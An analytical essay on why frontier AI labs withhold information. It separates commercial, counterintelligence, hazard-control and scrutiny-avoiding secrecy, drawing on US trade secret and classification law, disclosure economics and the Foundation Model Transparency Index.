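# Secrecy aimed at competitors, foreign states and the public: how to tell which kind AI companies practise

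## Four purposes of secrecy and the laws behind them

Secrecy is the deliberate withholding of information. Governments keep weapons, codes and informants secret, and businesses do the same with recipes, designs and customer lists. In artificial intelligence, secrecy mainly concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies publish a good deal about what their models can do and much less about how they made them. They say they withhold the rest because of competitors, foreign governments and people who would misuse it. Critics suspect they also want to escape criticism.

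A lab's secrecy looks much the same from outside whatever the motive, but how much respect it deserves depends on the motive. It helps to judge each decision to withhold information separately, because a company can have an excellent reason for keeping one document secret and a poor reason for withholding another.

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI described its new model as a Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. It said it had trained the model to predict the next piece of text, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted it with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, how it built the dataset and the details of its training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

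If the missing pages existed, OpenAI could want to keep them from four kinds of reader, each for a different reason. An engineer at a rival lab would learn which experiments to skip, and might save months. A foreign intelligence service would want the pages whether or not they had commercial value. Someone who wanted a model's help with a poison or a cyberattack would look for how OpenAI trained the model to refuse, and so perhaps for a way to undo that training. A lawyer acting for novelists would look for the description of the dataset.

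Secrecy has four purposes, which correspond to the four readers. Commercial secrecy is meant to stop competitors from copying or anticipating a company. Counterintelligence secrecy is meant to stop foreign states and their agents from obtaining something. Hazard control is secrecy meant to keep knowledge or capabilities from anyone who would do harm with them. Scrutiny avoidance is secrecy meant to prevent criticism, regulation, liability or embarrassment.

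| Purpose | Whom it excludes | Harm feared | Who may still know | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Competitors | A rival copies the product or anticipates the next one | Staff, partners and auditors under contract; officials | When competitors already know, or the product is out of date |
| Counterintelligence secrecy | Foreign states and their agents | A foreign state gains military, intelligence or industrial strength | Vetted people at home, including the home government and even domestic rivals | When the foreign state has the information, or it no longer confers an advantage |
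| Hazard control | Anyone who would do harm with it | An attack, for instance with a pathogen or malicious software | Vetted researchers, and people who can repair the weakness | When a defence is in place, or the knowledge has spread so far that withholding it achieves nothing |
| Scrutiny avoidance | The public, the press, regulators, courts, sometimes the company's own board | Criticism, regulation, liability or embarrassment | People who already know and have reason to keep quiet | No natural end; the motive fades once nobody can hold the company to account |

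The four purposes differ most in who may still have the information. An American lab could give its training method to an American rival without losing anything that counterintelligence secrecy protects, provided the rival guarded it equally well. For commercial secrecy, that would be about the worst outcome. Secrecy meant to control hazards still allows sharing with virologists, software maintainers and the rival's own safety staff. A company avoiding scrutiny can share the least, because it has to keep the information from any outsider competent to judge it.

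The audience a secret is kept from is not enough to identify its purpose. People who would build a weapon can read anything a lab publishes, so hazard control shuts out the whole public as a side effect. Scrutiny avoidance shuts out the public because the public might object. Both can lead a company to withhold the same information, and only the harm the company fears distinguishes them. Other audiences also overlap. A foreign AI company may be an ordinary competitor and, if its government controls it, also an arm of a foreign state.

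### Trade secrets

Commercial secrecy rests on the law of trade secrets. The federal definition, in section 1839 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information, including methods, processes, programs and code, so a training method can qualify. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction that federal judges in the western states can read to juries, adds that facts an employee has memorised can qualify, so a researcher who leaves a lab without any files may still take a trade secret with them.

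In 2016 Congress changed one phrase in the definition of a trade secret. The old test was whether "the public" generally knew the information. The test is now whether it is generally known to "another person who can obtain economic value" from it, which means a competitor. A technique that every frontier lab knows is therefore no longer a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it and the company marks its documents "confidential".

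A valid trade secret protects its owner only against certain ways of acquiring it. Congress counted theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means, and expressly excluded reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition. A rival that arrives at the same recipe as OpenAI through its own experiments therefore does not violate OpenAI's trade secret rights. Distillation is a harder case. It means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities without its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This somewhat resembles reverse engineering, but a customer may have promised in the terms of service not to do it, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give that promise.

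OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, shows how a withheld method gets out through both inside information and published research. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described an undisclosed technique that had improved the model's performance and would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, traced that story to inside information and identified the technique as recurrent depth, a design that runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded only that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The machine learning writer Raschka (2026) discussed the rumoured design in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers,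 and Hidden Reasoning*, using published research papers.

Anyone is allowed to do what Raschka did. An insider who leaked information in breach of a duty of confidentiality to OpenAI would be in a different legal position, even if the fact were the same. Those who most wanted that fact included rivals, who could copy a better architecture, and safety researchers, who wanted to know whether humans could still follow the model's reasoning.

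In 2016 Congress also made an exception to trade secret law for people who report wrongdoing. Nobody is criminally or civilly liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Disclosure in a court filing under seal is also protected. Employers must give notice of this immunity in any contract that governs confidential information. An employer that does not cannot recover exemplary damages (up to twice the ordinary damages) or attorney fees from an employee it did not notify.

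This immunity covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers, so it does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. It also covers only suspected violations of law. A worker who believes that a lab is running a serious risk that no law forbids has no immunity for saying so, even to a regulator.

### Theft for a foreign government

American law has no separate category of company information to be kept from foreign states. Instead, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines trade secrets and makes stealing them two different crimes, depending on who benefits. Sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code cover the same acts in nearly the same words: stealing a secret, copying or transmitting it, knowingly receiving it, attempting any of these, and conspiring to do them.

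Section 1831, on economic espionage, requires that the thief intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Section 1832, on theft of trade secrets, requires that the thief intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine, which the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* puts at a maximum of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. The maximum fine for an organisation is $10 million under section 1831 and $5 million under section 1832, or three times the value of the secret to the organisation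 if that is more.

So the more serious crime requires less proof of commercial gain or harm. A thief who gives a training method to a foreign ministry has committed economic espionage even if the ministry never makes money from it, and the prosecutor need not prove that the lab lost anything. Federal prosecutors can charge both economic espionage and theft of trade secrets over the same files, as they did against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

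Commercial secrecy can be hard to tell from counterintelligence secrecy when the secrets are kept from a foreign company. Congress defined a foreign instrumentality as an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A private company abroad with no such tie is a competitor. Whether a foreign AI company has such a tie may depend on shareholdings, subsidies and informal pressure that its American rivals cannot see, so a lab that guards its secrets from that company may not know which kind of secrecy it is practising.

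The words "trade secret" on a document are also poor evidence of purpose, because the same legal label covers both. These sections punish people who take secrets but do not require owners to keep them, so a lab that publishes its own training method commits no offence under them.

### Classification

Government officials do not have that freedom. Classification is the government's legal system for restricting official information according to the damage its disclosure would do to national security. US presidents have set most of its rules by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, names the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs nuclear weapons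 information, as the most notable exception.

President Obama set the current classification rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, when the head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification, described them as the governing rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

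Under the order an official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

1. The official has original classification authority. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
2. The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. They include military plans, intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
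4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. Officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about whether to do so, and must choose the lower level if they are in doubt about which one applies. Obama also forbade classification for certain purposes, such as hiding embarrassment. Harper complains that the central phrase, "damage to the national security", is vague enough for officials to disagree about the same document.

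Most of what frontier labs know falls outside the classification system because of the condition about government control. An engineer at a private lab cannot classify a training method, and an official can do so only if the government owns, commissioned or controls it, however dangerous it looks. Private labs' information enters the system mainly through contract work. A government contractor who originates information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

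Classification serves two of the four purposes at once. The Congressional Research Service describes the aim of classification as preventing persons, organisations or nations from using information to harm the United States, which covers both foreign spies and lone bomb-makers. In practice, the system excludes everyone except readers who have a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know.

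Classification also has an end date. When classifying information, an official sets a date or event for its release. Failing that, the limit is normally 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The exceptions at this stage are information that would reveal confidential human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A notice from ISOO (2026) restates the rule that historically valuable records become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency already holds an approved exemption. In practice, declassification is slow. In August 2026 the panel that hears declassification appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. By contrast, Congress set no term for trade secrets, which last as long as they stay valuable and secret.

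### Dangerous knowledge

Hardly any law covers hazard control, but it does have a vocabulary, which comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because merely knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be enough for a capable team to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a particularly potent idea that was already public, since an adversary with many options gains from learning which one the experts worry about.

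The attention hazard makes it harder to decide when hazard control should end. A lab might keep quiet about a published technique on the ground that discussing it would advertise it. That argument is respectable but also convenient, because it can justify silence about almost anything. Bostrom pointed out, however, that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable.

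Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers all four purposes of secrecy, not only hazard control. His catalogue includes the enemy hazard, where information strengthens a hostile party, with national security as the standard case. It also includes the competitiveness hazard, including the intellectual property hazard, where a rival firm obtains what a company knows, and the embarrassment hazard, the risk of distress or reputational damage when awkward facts come out. Bostrom observed that a criminal faces an information hazard, from the criminal's own point of view, when the police might learn where to look. A company that withholds something as an "information hazard" has therefore not said who would be harmed, which is the point at issue.

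No general US statute specifies which knowledge is too dangerous for a company to publish, or protects a secret because it is dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act does something similar for nuclear weapons, and classification does so for information under government control. Outside these areas, a lab decides for itself what to keep secret and relies on contracts and trade secret law. Trade secret law is poorly suited to this because it protects only information with economic value, and some of the most hazardous things a lab might learn, such as a toxin-making step that its model explained too well during a test, may have no commercial value.

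### Scrutiny, which has no law of its own

No law protects information just because its release would bring criticism on the holder. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny can use a protection meant for something else, by calling the material a trade secret, binding staff with confidentiality agreements, or citing security. Often it does not need to, because a private company can say nothing unless a specific rule requires disclosure.

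Avoiding scrutiny can protect a company's money, just as commercial secrecy can. As Bostrom pointed out, reputation and brand make up much of the value of many firms. An embarrassment can cost billions, so a lab could fairly say that hiding a humiliating test result protects its business. The two motives differ in how disclosure would harm the company. Disclosing a commercial secret harms it because a competitor uses the information. Disclosing what it hid to avoid scrutiny harms it because customers, regulators or judges learn something true and act on it, as markets and laws rely on them to do.

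There is still a decent case for some protection from scrutiny. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found that after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts, its members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Safety staff at a lab might likewise write more candid memos if they did not expect the press to publish them. This is a reason to keep drafts and deliberations private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the memos' findings.

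### What the labs hold

The information that frontier labs could withhold falls mostly into five groups:

- Model weights. Whoever copies them has the model, without the cost of training it. They interest rivals, spies and criminals, and would tell a reporter very little.
- Training methods and data. The method is worth most to competitors, while the data may also interest copyright holders and privacy regulators.
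- Test results. These show what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail. The same report may contain a dangerous recipe and an embarrassing percentage.
- Incident records. These cover break-ins, misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the models themselves. Details of a flaw that the lab has not yet repaired would help an attacker, and the fact that it happened would help a critic.
- Unreleased models. Here the lab may withhold the model, its abilities or the fact that it exists.

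A company can have several reasons to keep the same thing secret. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and a competitor can use those traces to train a copy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting the exact traces on grounds of cyber safety, which is hazard control, and also discussed the national security implications of copying, which fall under counterintelligence secrecy. OpenAI would also lose customers if competitors obtained the traces.

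## What each purpose predicts a company will hide

If OpenAI published the reasoning traces it wants to protect, competitors, foreign intelligence services, criminals and reporters could all read them on the same day. A lab that hides a fact from rivals therefore also hides it from voters and regulators, so the fact that it has not published something fits all four purposes equally well.

An outsider learns more from how a company withholds information than from what it withholds. The signs to look at are whom the company lets in, what it releases in part, and when it stops withholding. Whom it lets in is especially revealing, because a company avoiding public scrutiny can admit fewer people than one guarding against competitors or foreign states.

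*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows a fact that two listeners do not and can make any claim about it without penalty. In one example, a firm's statements reach both its investors and a rival that is thinking of entering its market. If only investors are listening, the firm may have good reason to be honest. If the rival is listening too, and the firm cares more about keeping it out than about what investors believe, the firm will play down its prospects whatever the truth, and investors will learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

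A firm that wants to inform investors without informing competitors can talk to the investors privately. Likewise, an AI lab that keeps something from the public for honest commercial reasons has no reason to refuse to share it in confidence.

A second audience can also keep a speaker honest. A company may want to exaggerate its profits to bond raters and understate them to its union, but it cannot do both in one public statement. A lab that wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless must choose one impression to give when it addresses both at once.

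### Why silence counts as bad news

Farrell and Gibbons dealt with claims that nobody can check, such as a lab's statement that its private tests found nothing dangerous. In theory, silence counts much more heavily against a company that can prove what it says. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot lie about them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. The buyer knows that the salesman earns more by selling more, and so assumes that whatever he leaves out is unfavourable. Milgrom proved that the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

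For example, suppose that companies' true values range evenly from 0 to 100 and that each company can prove its value for free. If they all stay silent, investors can do no better than value each one at the average, 50. Every company worth more than 50 will therefore disclose its value. Investors then know that the silent companies are worth between 0 and 50, so they value each at 25. Companies worth more than 25 then disclose, investors value the rest at 12.5, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. In the end, only a company worth nothing has no reason to disclose, so investors can infer its value from its silence.

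Frontier labs do not disclose everything, so some of Milgrom's assumptions must fail for them. He assumed that communication is free and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

### How a real commercial cost shelters bad news

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that companies lose nothing by revealing information. The most plausible reason for the loss in his model is that competitors use what they learn. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia 2001) restates the model in a simpler form. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough 1993) describes the company's choice as a trade-off between the benefits of disclosure and the harm others do by using the information strategically.

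Suppose that disclosure costs every company the same amount, *c*, and keep the values from 0 to 100. A company worth *x* that discloses ends up with *x* − *c*. A company that stays silent gets whatever investors think a silent company is worth. The best companies still gain by disclosing, so there is some cut-off below which companies stay silent. If the cut-off is *x*, the silent companies range from 0 to *x* and investors value them at the average, *x*/2. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

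*x* − *c* = *x*/2, and therefore *x* = 2*c*.

When *c* = 0, every company discloses. When *c* = 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors value each silent company at 10. When *c* = 30, the cut-off rises to 60, so three companies in five stay silent, and investors value each of them at 30. Once *c* reaches 50, no company discloses.

When *c* = 10, investors value a silent company worth 15 at 10, and it stays silent only because disclosing would leave it with 5. A silent company worth 5 would also lose by disclosing, but it benefits from being valued at 10 and would stay silent even if disclosure cost it nothing. Both could truthfully tell a judge that disclosure would help their competitors.

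A real commercial cost of disclosure therefore also lets companies hide bad news, and the higher the cost, the more they can hide. When *c* = 30, a respectable company worth 55 stays silent, which makes silence look better for one worth 5. So even with proof that competitors would benefit from a withheld document, the document may still contain something embarrassing, and finding something embarrassing in it does not show that the company invented the commercial reason.

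The model makes the strong assumption that managers want to raise the company's current market value even at the expense of later returns. Verrecchia called this the thorniest problem with the early work. It may be less of a problem for frontier labs than for most firms, because companies that need to raise money can reasonably care about their current valuation.

Companies can also stay silent when disclosure has no commercial cost, if outsiders do not know whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose that disclosure is free again but only three companies in four know their own value. The cut-off is then 33. Of 100 companies, the silent ones are the 25 that do not know their value, worth 50 on average, and 25 that know they are worth less than 33, which average about 17. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value any silent company at the average of both, which is 33.

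This case fits AI testing well. If outsiders cannot tell whether a lab tested a model for a dangerous ability, a lab that hides a result it dislikes looks the same as one that never ran the test. Labs could prevent this by listing the tests they ran, even if they kept the results confidential.

Real audiences are also more trusting than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which senders could reveal or withhold what they knew. Senders revealed favourable information and hid the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public rarely gets such feedback about a lab's unpublished files.

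### Six tests

A company that gives a reason for secrecy is claiming that disclosure would do a particular kind of harm, such as helping a rival or an attacker. In the worked example, secrecy ends when disclosure does no harm. An outsider can therefore look for a situation where disclosure would do almost none of the harm the company cites, and see whether the company still keeps quiet. Five of the tests in the table work this way. The bad-news test instead compares what a company hides with what it discloses.

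| Test | Commercial secrecy | Counterintelligence secrecy | Hazard control | Scrutiny avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior-knowledge:** does the secrecy continue after the audience it is said to exclude already has the information? | No | No | Usually not, unless publicity would attract new attackers | Yes, if the public still does not know |
| **Confidential-reviewer:** will the company show the information to a trusted outsider who must keep the details secret but may report a judgement? | Yes, if the reviewer has no ties to rivals | Yes, if the reviewer is vetted and the premises are secure | Yes, especially to an expert on the danger | No, or only if the company controls the report |
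| **Bad-news:** does the company withhold unfavourable information more often than favourable information of equal sensitivity? | No; methods that work are the most worth hiding | No | No | Yes |
| **Partial-release:** does the company publish the parts that do not carry the stated risk? | Yes: results without methods | Yes, though cautiously, because a spy can combine fragments | Yes: findings without recipes | No, or only the flattering parts |
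| **Expiry:** does the secrecy end when the stated danger has passed? | Yes, when the product is out of date | Yes, perhaps after decades | Yes, once a defence exists, which may be never | No |
| **Changed-threat:** does the secrecy tighten or loosen when the threat from one audience changes and the others stay the same? | It follows competition | It follows espionage | It follows attackers' abilities and the state of defences | It follows lawsuits, investigations and bad press |

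*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, supports the prior-knowledge test. It argues that developers can publish what their competitors already know with "minimal, if any, cost to competitive advantage". The report also describes a case that would fail the test badly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming accurately, and their findings matched independent academic projections, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Competitors could have gained little from a forecast that academics were already making, but the public did not know that ExxonMobil's own scientists agreed with it.

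The test is hard to apply because it is difficult to find out what the excluded audience knows. A rival that has heard a rumour about a training method may still want the company to confirm it, because confirmation would show that the experiment is worth paying for. OpenAI could give that reason for not discussing the design that reporters attributed to GPT-6 Astra. The test also cannot separate commercial from counterintelligence secrecy when a foreign company is both a competitor and an arm of its government. If the purpose is hazard control, continued silence may be innocent, because discussing even known information can draw dangerous attention to it (the attention hazard).

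*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applies something close to the bad-news test to safety frameworks, the documents in which labs say how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. It traces 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and checks, for every material change, whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would have learned about it. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings, and the gap appeared in seven of the eight pairs where the two could be compared.

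Commercial secrecy cannot easily explain that gap, because a rival can compare two published versions. But a developer concerned only with its image would have announced its improvements, and developers left about half of those unannounced. Much of the silence therefore looks like inattention, and only the 18-point difference is evidence that developers wanted to avoid criticism. The coding also relied heavily on a Claude model, with one human author individually reviewing 244 of the 710 entries, so the gap's exact size is less certain than its direction.

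The bad-news test has other weaknesses. The example with *c* = 10 shows that a company can hide bad news even when disclosure has a real cost, so a lopsided pattern shows that the company wants to look good but does not disprove its stated reason. Readers also differ about which news is bad. A high score for finding software flaws may please investors and alarm a regulator. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) argues that a company unsure of its audience's preferences may do best to say nothing. Some silence also comes from people who feel no need to boast. The paper mentions a finding that the highest-rated restaurants do not display their hygiene ratings, while restaurants rated a little lower do, to stand out from those below them.

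A company can also defeat the test by keeping quiet about nearly everything. In *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, Grubb (2011) showed that a sender can benefit from hiding good news along with the bad, because audiences then read less into any single silence. A lab with that reputation would hide bad news without showing a bias towards hiding it.

Verrecchia observed that in many disclosure models a company does better by committing in advance to publish everything or nothing than by choosing afterwards. A lab's commercial explanation for withholding results is therefore less convincing if it could have made such a commitment but instead decides test by test, after seeing each score.

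When a company releases only part of its findings, the part it withholds is evidence of its purpose. Suppose a test finds that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen in 12% of attempts. Hazard control explains why the lab would delete the instructions that the model produced, but not why it would delete the 12% figure. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argued that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, particularly if other models have already demonstrated those risks, but should give specific vulnerabilities first to the people who can repair them. The same approach works for commercial secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers summarise at a high level how they use models inside the company, such as for writing code or generating training data, so that they need not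 reveal their working methods.

A company that publishes parts of a document may still pick the parts that suit it. In Milgrom's model, when a buyer can absorb only a few of a salesman's facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A lab that publishes ten of its hundred test results could do the same, and justify publishing only ten by saying that nobody would read all hundred.

How long a company keeps a secret can also indicate its purpose. Verrecchia's original model allowed for commercial costs that fade. In the arithmetic above, a company worth 40 stays silent while disclosure costs 30 and speaks once the cost has fallen to 10. If secrecy is aimed at competitors, companies should therefore eventually publish obsolete training methods, and a lab that still guarded a method that it and its rivals had all abandoned would need another explanation. This test is slow, and it cannot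 separate scrutiny avoidance from hazard control when the danger is permanent, as it may be with the recipe for a lethal pathogen.

The changed-threat test could give the clearest answers, but it is the hardest to run because threats seldom change one at a time. When a foreign lab catches up, American labs face stronger competition and, perhaps, a more capable foreign state. Even when only competition changes, economists disagree about whether firms will disclose more or less. Verrecchia's survey describes models in which the threat of a new entrant encourages disclosure and others in which competition among established firms discourages it. So the test works best on an event that matters to only one audience. For example, if novelists sue a lab over its training data, the lawsuit doesn't make the dataset more useful to rivals, spies or people trying to poison it, so a lab that stopped describing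 its datasets that week would be reacting to the lawsuit.

### Running the confidential-reviewer test

The two silent companies worth 15 and 5 show why confidential review is informative. Suppose an auditor offers to examine each company's books in private and publish only a valuation, without the details that rivals could use, so that accepting has no commercial cost. Investors currently value both companies at 10, so the one worth 15 accepts and the one worth 5 declines. But once every company worth more than 10 has accepted, investors value those that remain silent at 5, and the unravelling starts again.

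Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar arrangement for AI labs in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would read confidential files and interview staff, working on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They would sign nondisclosure agreements and be liable for leaks. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give them a conflict of interest. The auditors would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and would publish a summary or a redacted version.

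Their proposal has four levels of assurance. A review at the lowest level would be a weak test of secrecy, because it typically lasts a few weeks and the auditors mostly test the model from outside and take the company's statements at face value. At the second level, auditors spend months reading internal documents and repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch a lab that publishes only its favourable results, though not a long and careful deception. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the lowest level would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. A frontier lab could not credibly refuse either review because of the cost.

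The terms of outside access matter as much as the access itself. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually let outsiders in under individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A lab that chooses its reviewer, limits the questions and can veto the report has not really opened itself to outside scrutiny. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Auditors would then reason like Milgrom's suspicious buyer, but unlike most of the public, they would know that the company had withheld something.

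All three of the more respectable purposes allow trusted people in, so an outsider can't tell them apart just from a lab's willingness to accept a reviewer. The lab's conditions for accepting one are more informative. A lab that objects to auditors who also work for its rivals is probably protecting a commercial secret. Limits on foreign nationals suggest counterintelligence, although export control law may require them anyway. A lab that cares only about dangerous knowledge should not mind if a trustworthy biosecurity expert also advises a competitor.

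A lab may reasonably refuse to let a copy of its model weights leave its control, because a leak cannot be undone. But that is a reason to have reviewers come to the weights, which technology may soon make easier. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects both the lab's model and the evaluator's tests, though so far only on small systems that are not in production.

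### When several purposes apply at once

One could object that this approach is mistaken, because secrecy usually has several purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate reasons for saying little about training data, and a lab could have all three in mind. Disclosing how a lab monitors its own models can both help attackers and damage the lab's reputation. The lawyer who deletes a sentence, the security chief who approves the deletion and the executive who never reads the document may also have different motives, or none. Zhu borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, in which specialisation stops any part of an organisation from seeing the whole, so information can stay hidden although nobody decided to hide it.

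These points mean we cannot identify a single motive for a company, but we can still determine whether a given purpose would have been enough on its own to produce a particular decision. The commercial cost is the only sufficient reason for the company worth 15 to stay silent, whereas the company worth 5 would also stay silent just to hide its low value.

Fear of rivals may explain why a company hides some facts about its training data but not others. It would probably have been enough reason for OpenAI to withhold the exact mixture of texts it used to train GPT-4 and how it filtered them. It is less clear that this fear would have been enough reason to withhold whether authors had consented to the use of their books, because rivals would learn little about training from that.

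If a company's stated purpose is not enough to explain its secrecy, the company did not necessarily lie. Its staff may have been careless or overcautious, or may have applied a blanket rule to a document that did not need it. But the stated purpose was not the only cause, and a regulator can fairly ask what else contributed. If several purposes were each enough to explain the secrecy, no outside test will identify which one motivated the people involved, and there may be no fact about which one did.

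Knowing why a lab withholds information helps a regulator decide how to get it. If the lab's reasons are only commercial, the regulator can offer to keep the information confidential, and should get it. That offer will not work if the lab would also withhold the information just to avoid scrutiny, because the regulator is one of the people it is hiding from. The regulator will then need a legal power to demand the information.

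## What AI companies withhold and the reasons they give

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the fullest public record of what AI companies withhold, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large general-purpose models of the kind frontier labs train. The researchers write 100 questions that a company could answer publicly, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model, and award a point for each adequate answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third and latest edition.

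The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 questions: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, chiefly data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its use after release. The researchers asked 23 companies to answer the questions themselves. Seven did, and the researchers answered for six others from public documents. Two people scored each answer independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and every company could then contest its score.

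The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The latest fall is smaller than it looks, because the researchers made many questions stricter for 2025 and kept only nine of the hundred unchanged. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

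Companies disclose least about how they make their models. On average they earned 15% of the points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, 26% for computing power and 31% for how they acquired the data. They disclosed about as little about how much people use the models (25%) and who uses them for what (29%), but earned 69% for explaining which uses they forbid. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model.

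This pattern fits commercial secrecy, since a rival could copy a training recipe but would gain nothing from a list of forbidden uses. It fits an attempt to avoid scrutiny about as well, since training data attracts lawsuits and electricity use attracts protests, while company lawyers want the list of forbidden uses to be public.

No company, not even IBM, which scored 95 on the index, published how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. Overlap inflates a score, much as a student does better on an exam she has already seen. Commercial secrecy does not explain this gap very well, because a rival would gain little from knowing the overlap. The figure would help buyers judge how far to trust the advertised results. But the companies may never have measured it, and the index does not show whether a company is withholding the figure or does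 not have it.

The index also counts as withheld a good deal of information that nobody decided to hide, some of which companies published simply because they were asked. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to fill in the answers themselves, each company published new information on an average of 16.6 questions. In 2025, companies' corrections and additions during scoring raised the average score by almost 10 points.

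### Which companies publish more

Five of the 13 companies let anyone download the weights of their main model. They averaged 50 points, against 35 for the other eight. IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 80, account for that gap. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are far more influential open developers, averaged about 30. A company can release its weights and still have a commercial reason to withhold its methods, because the weights don't reveal how to train the next model.

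The kind of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23, and the seven that sell to both averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask about a model's risks because they take on those risks when they build products on it. Such customers behave like Milgrom's suspicious buyer, who notices what the seller has left out.

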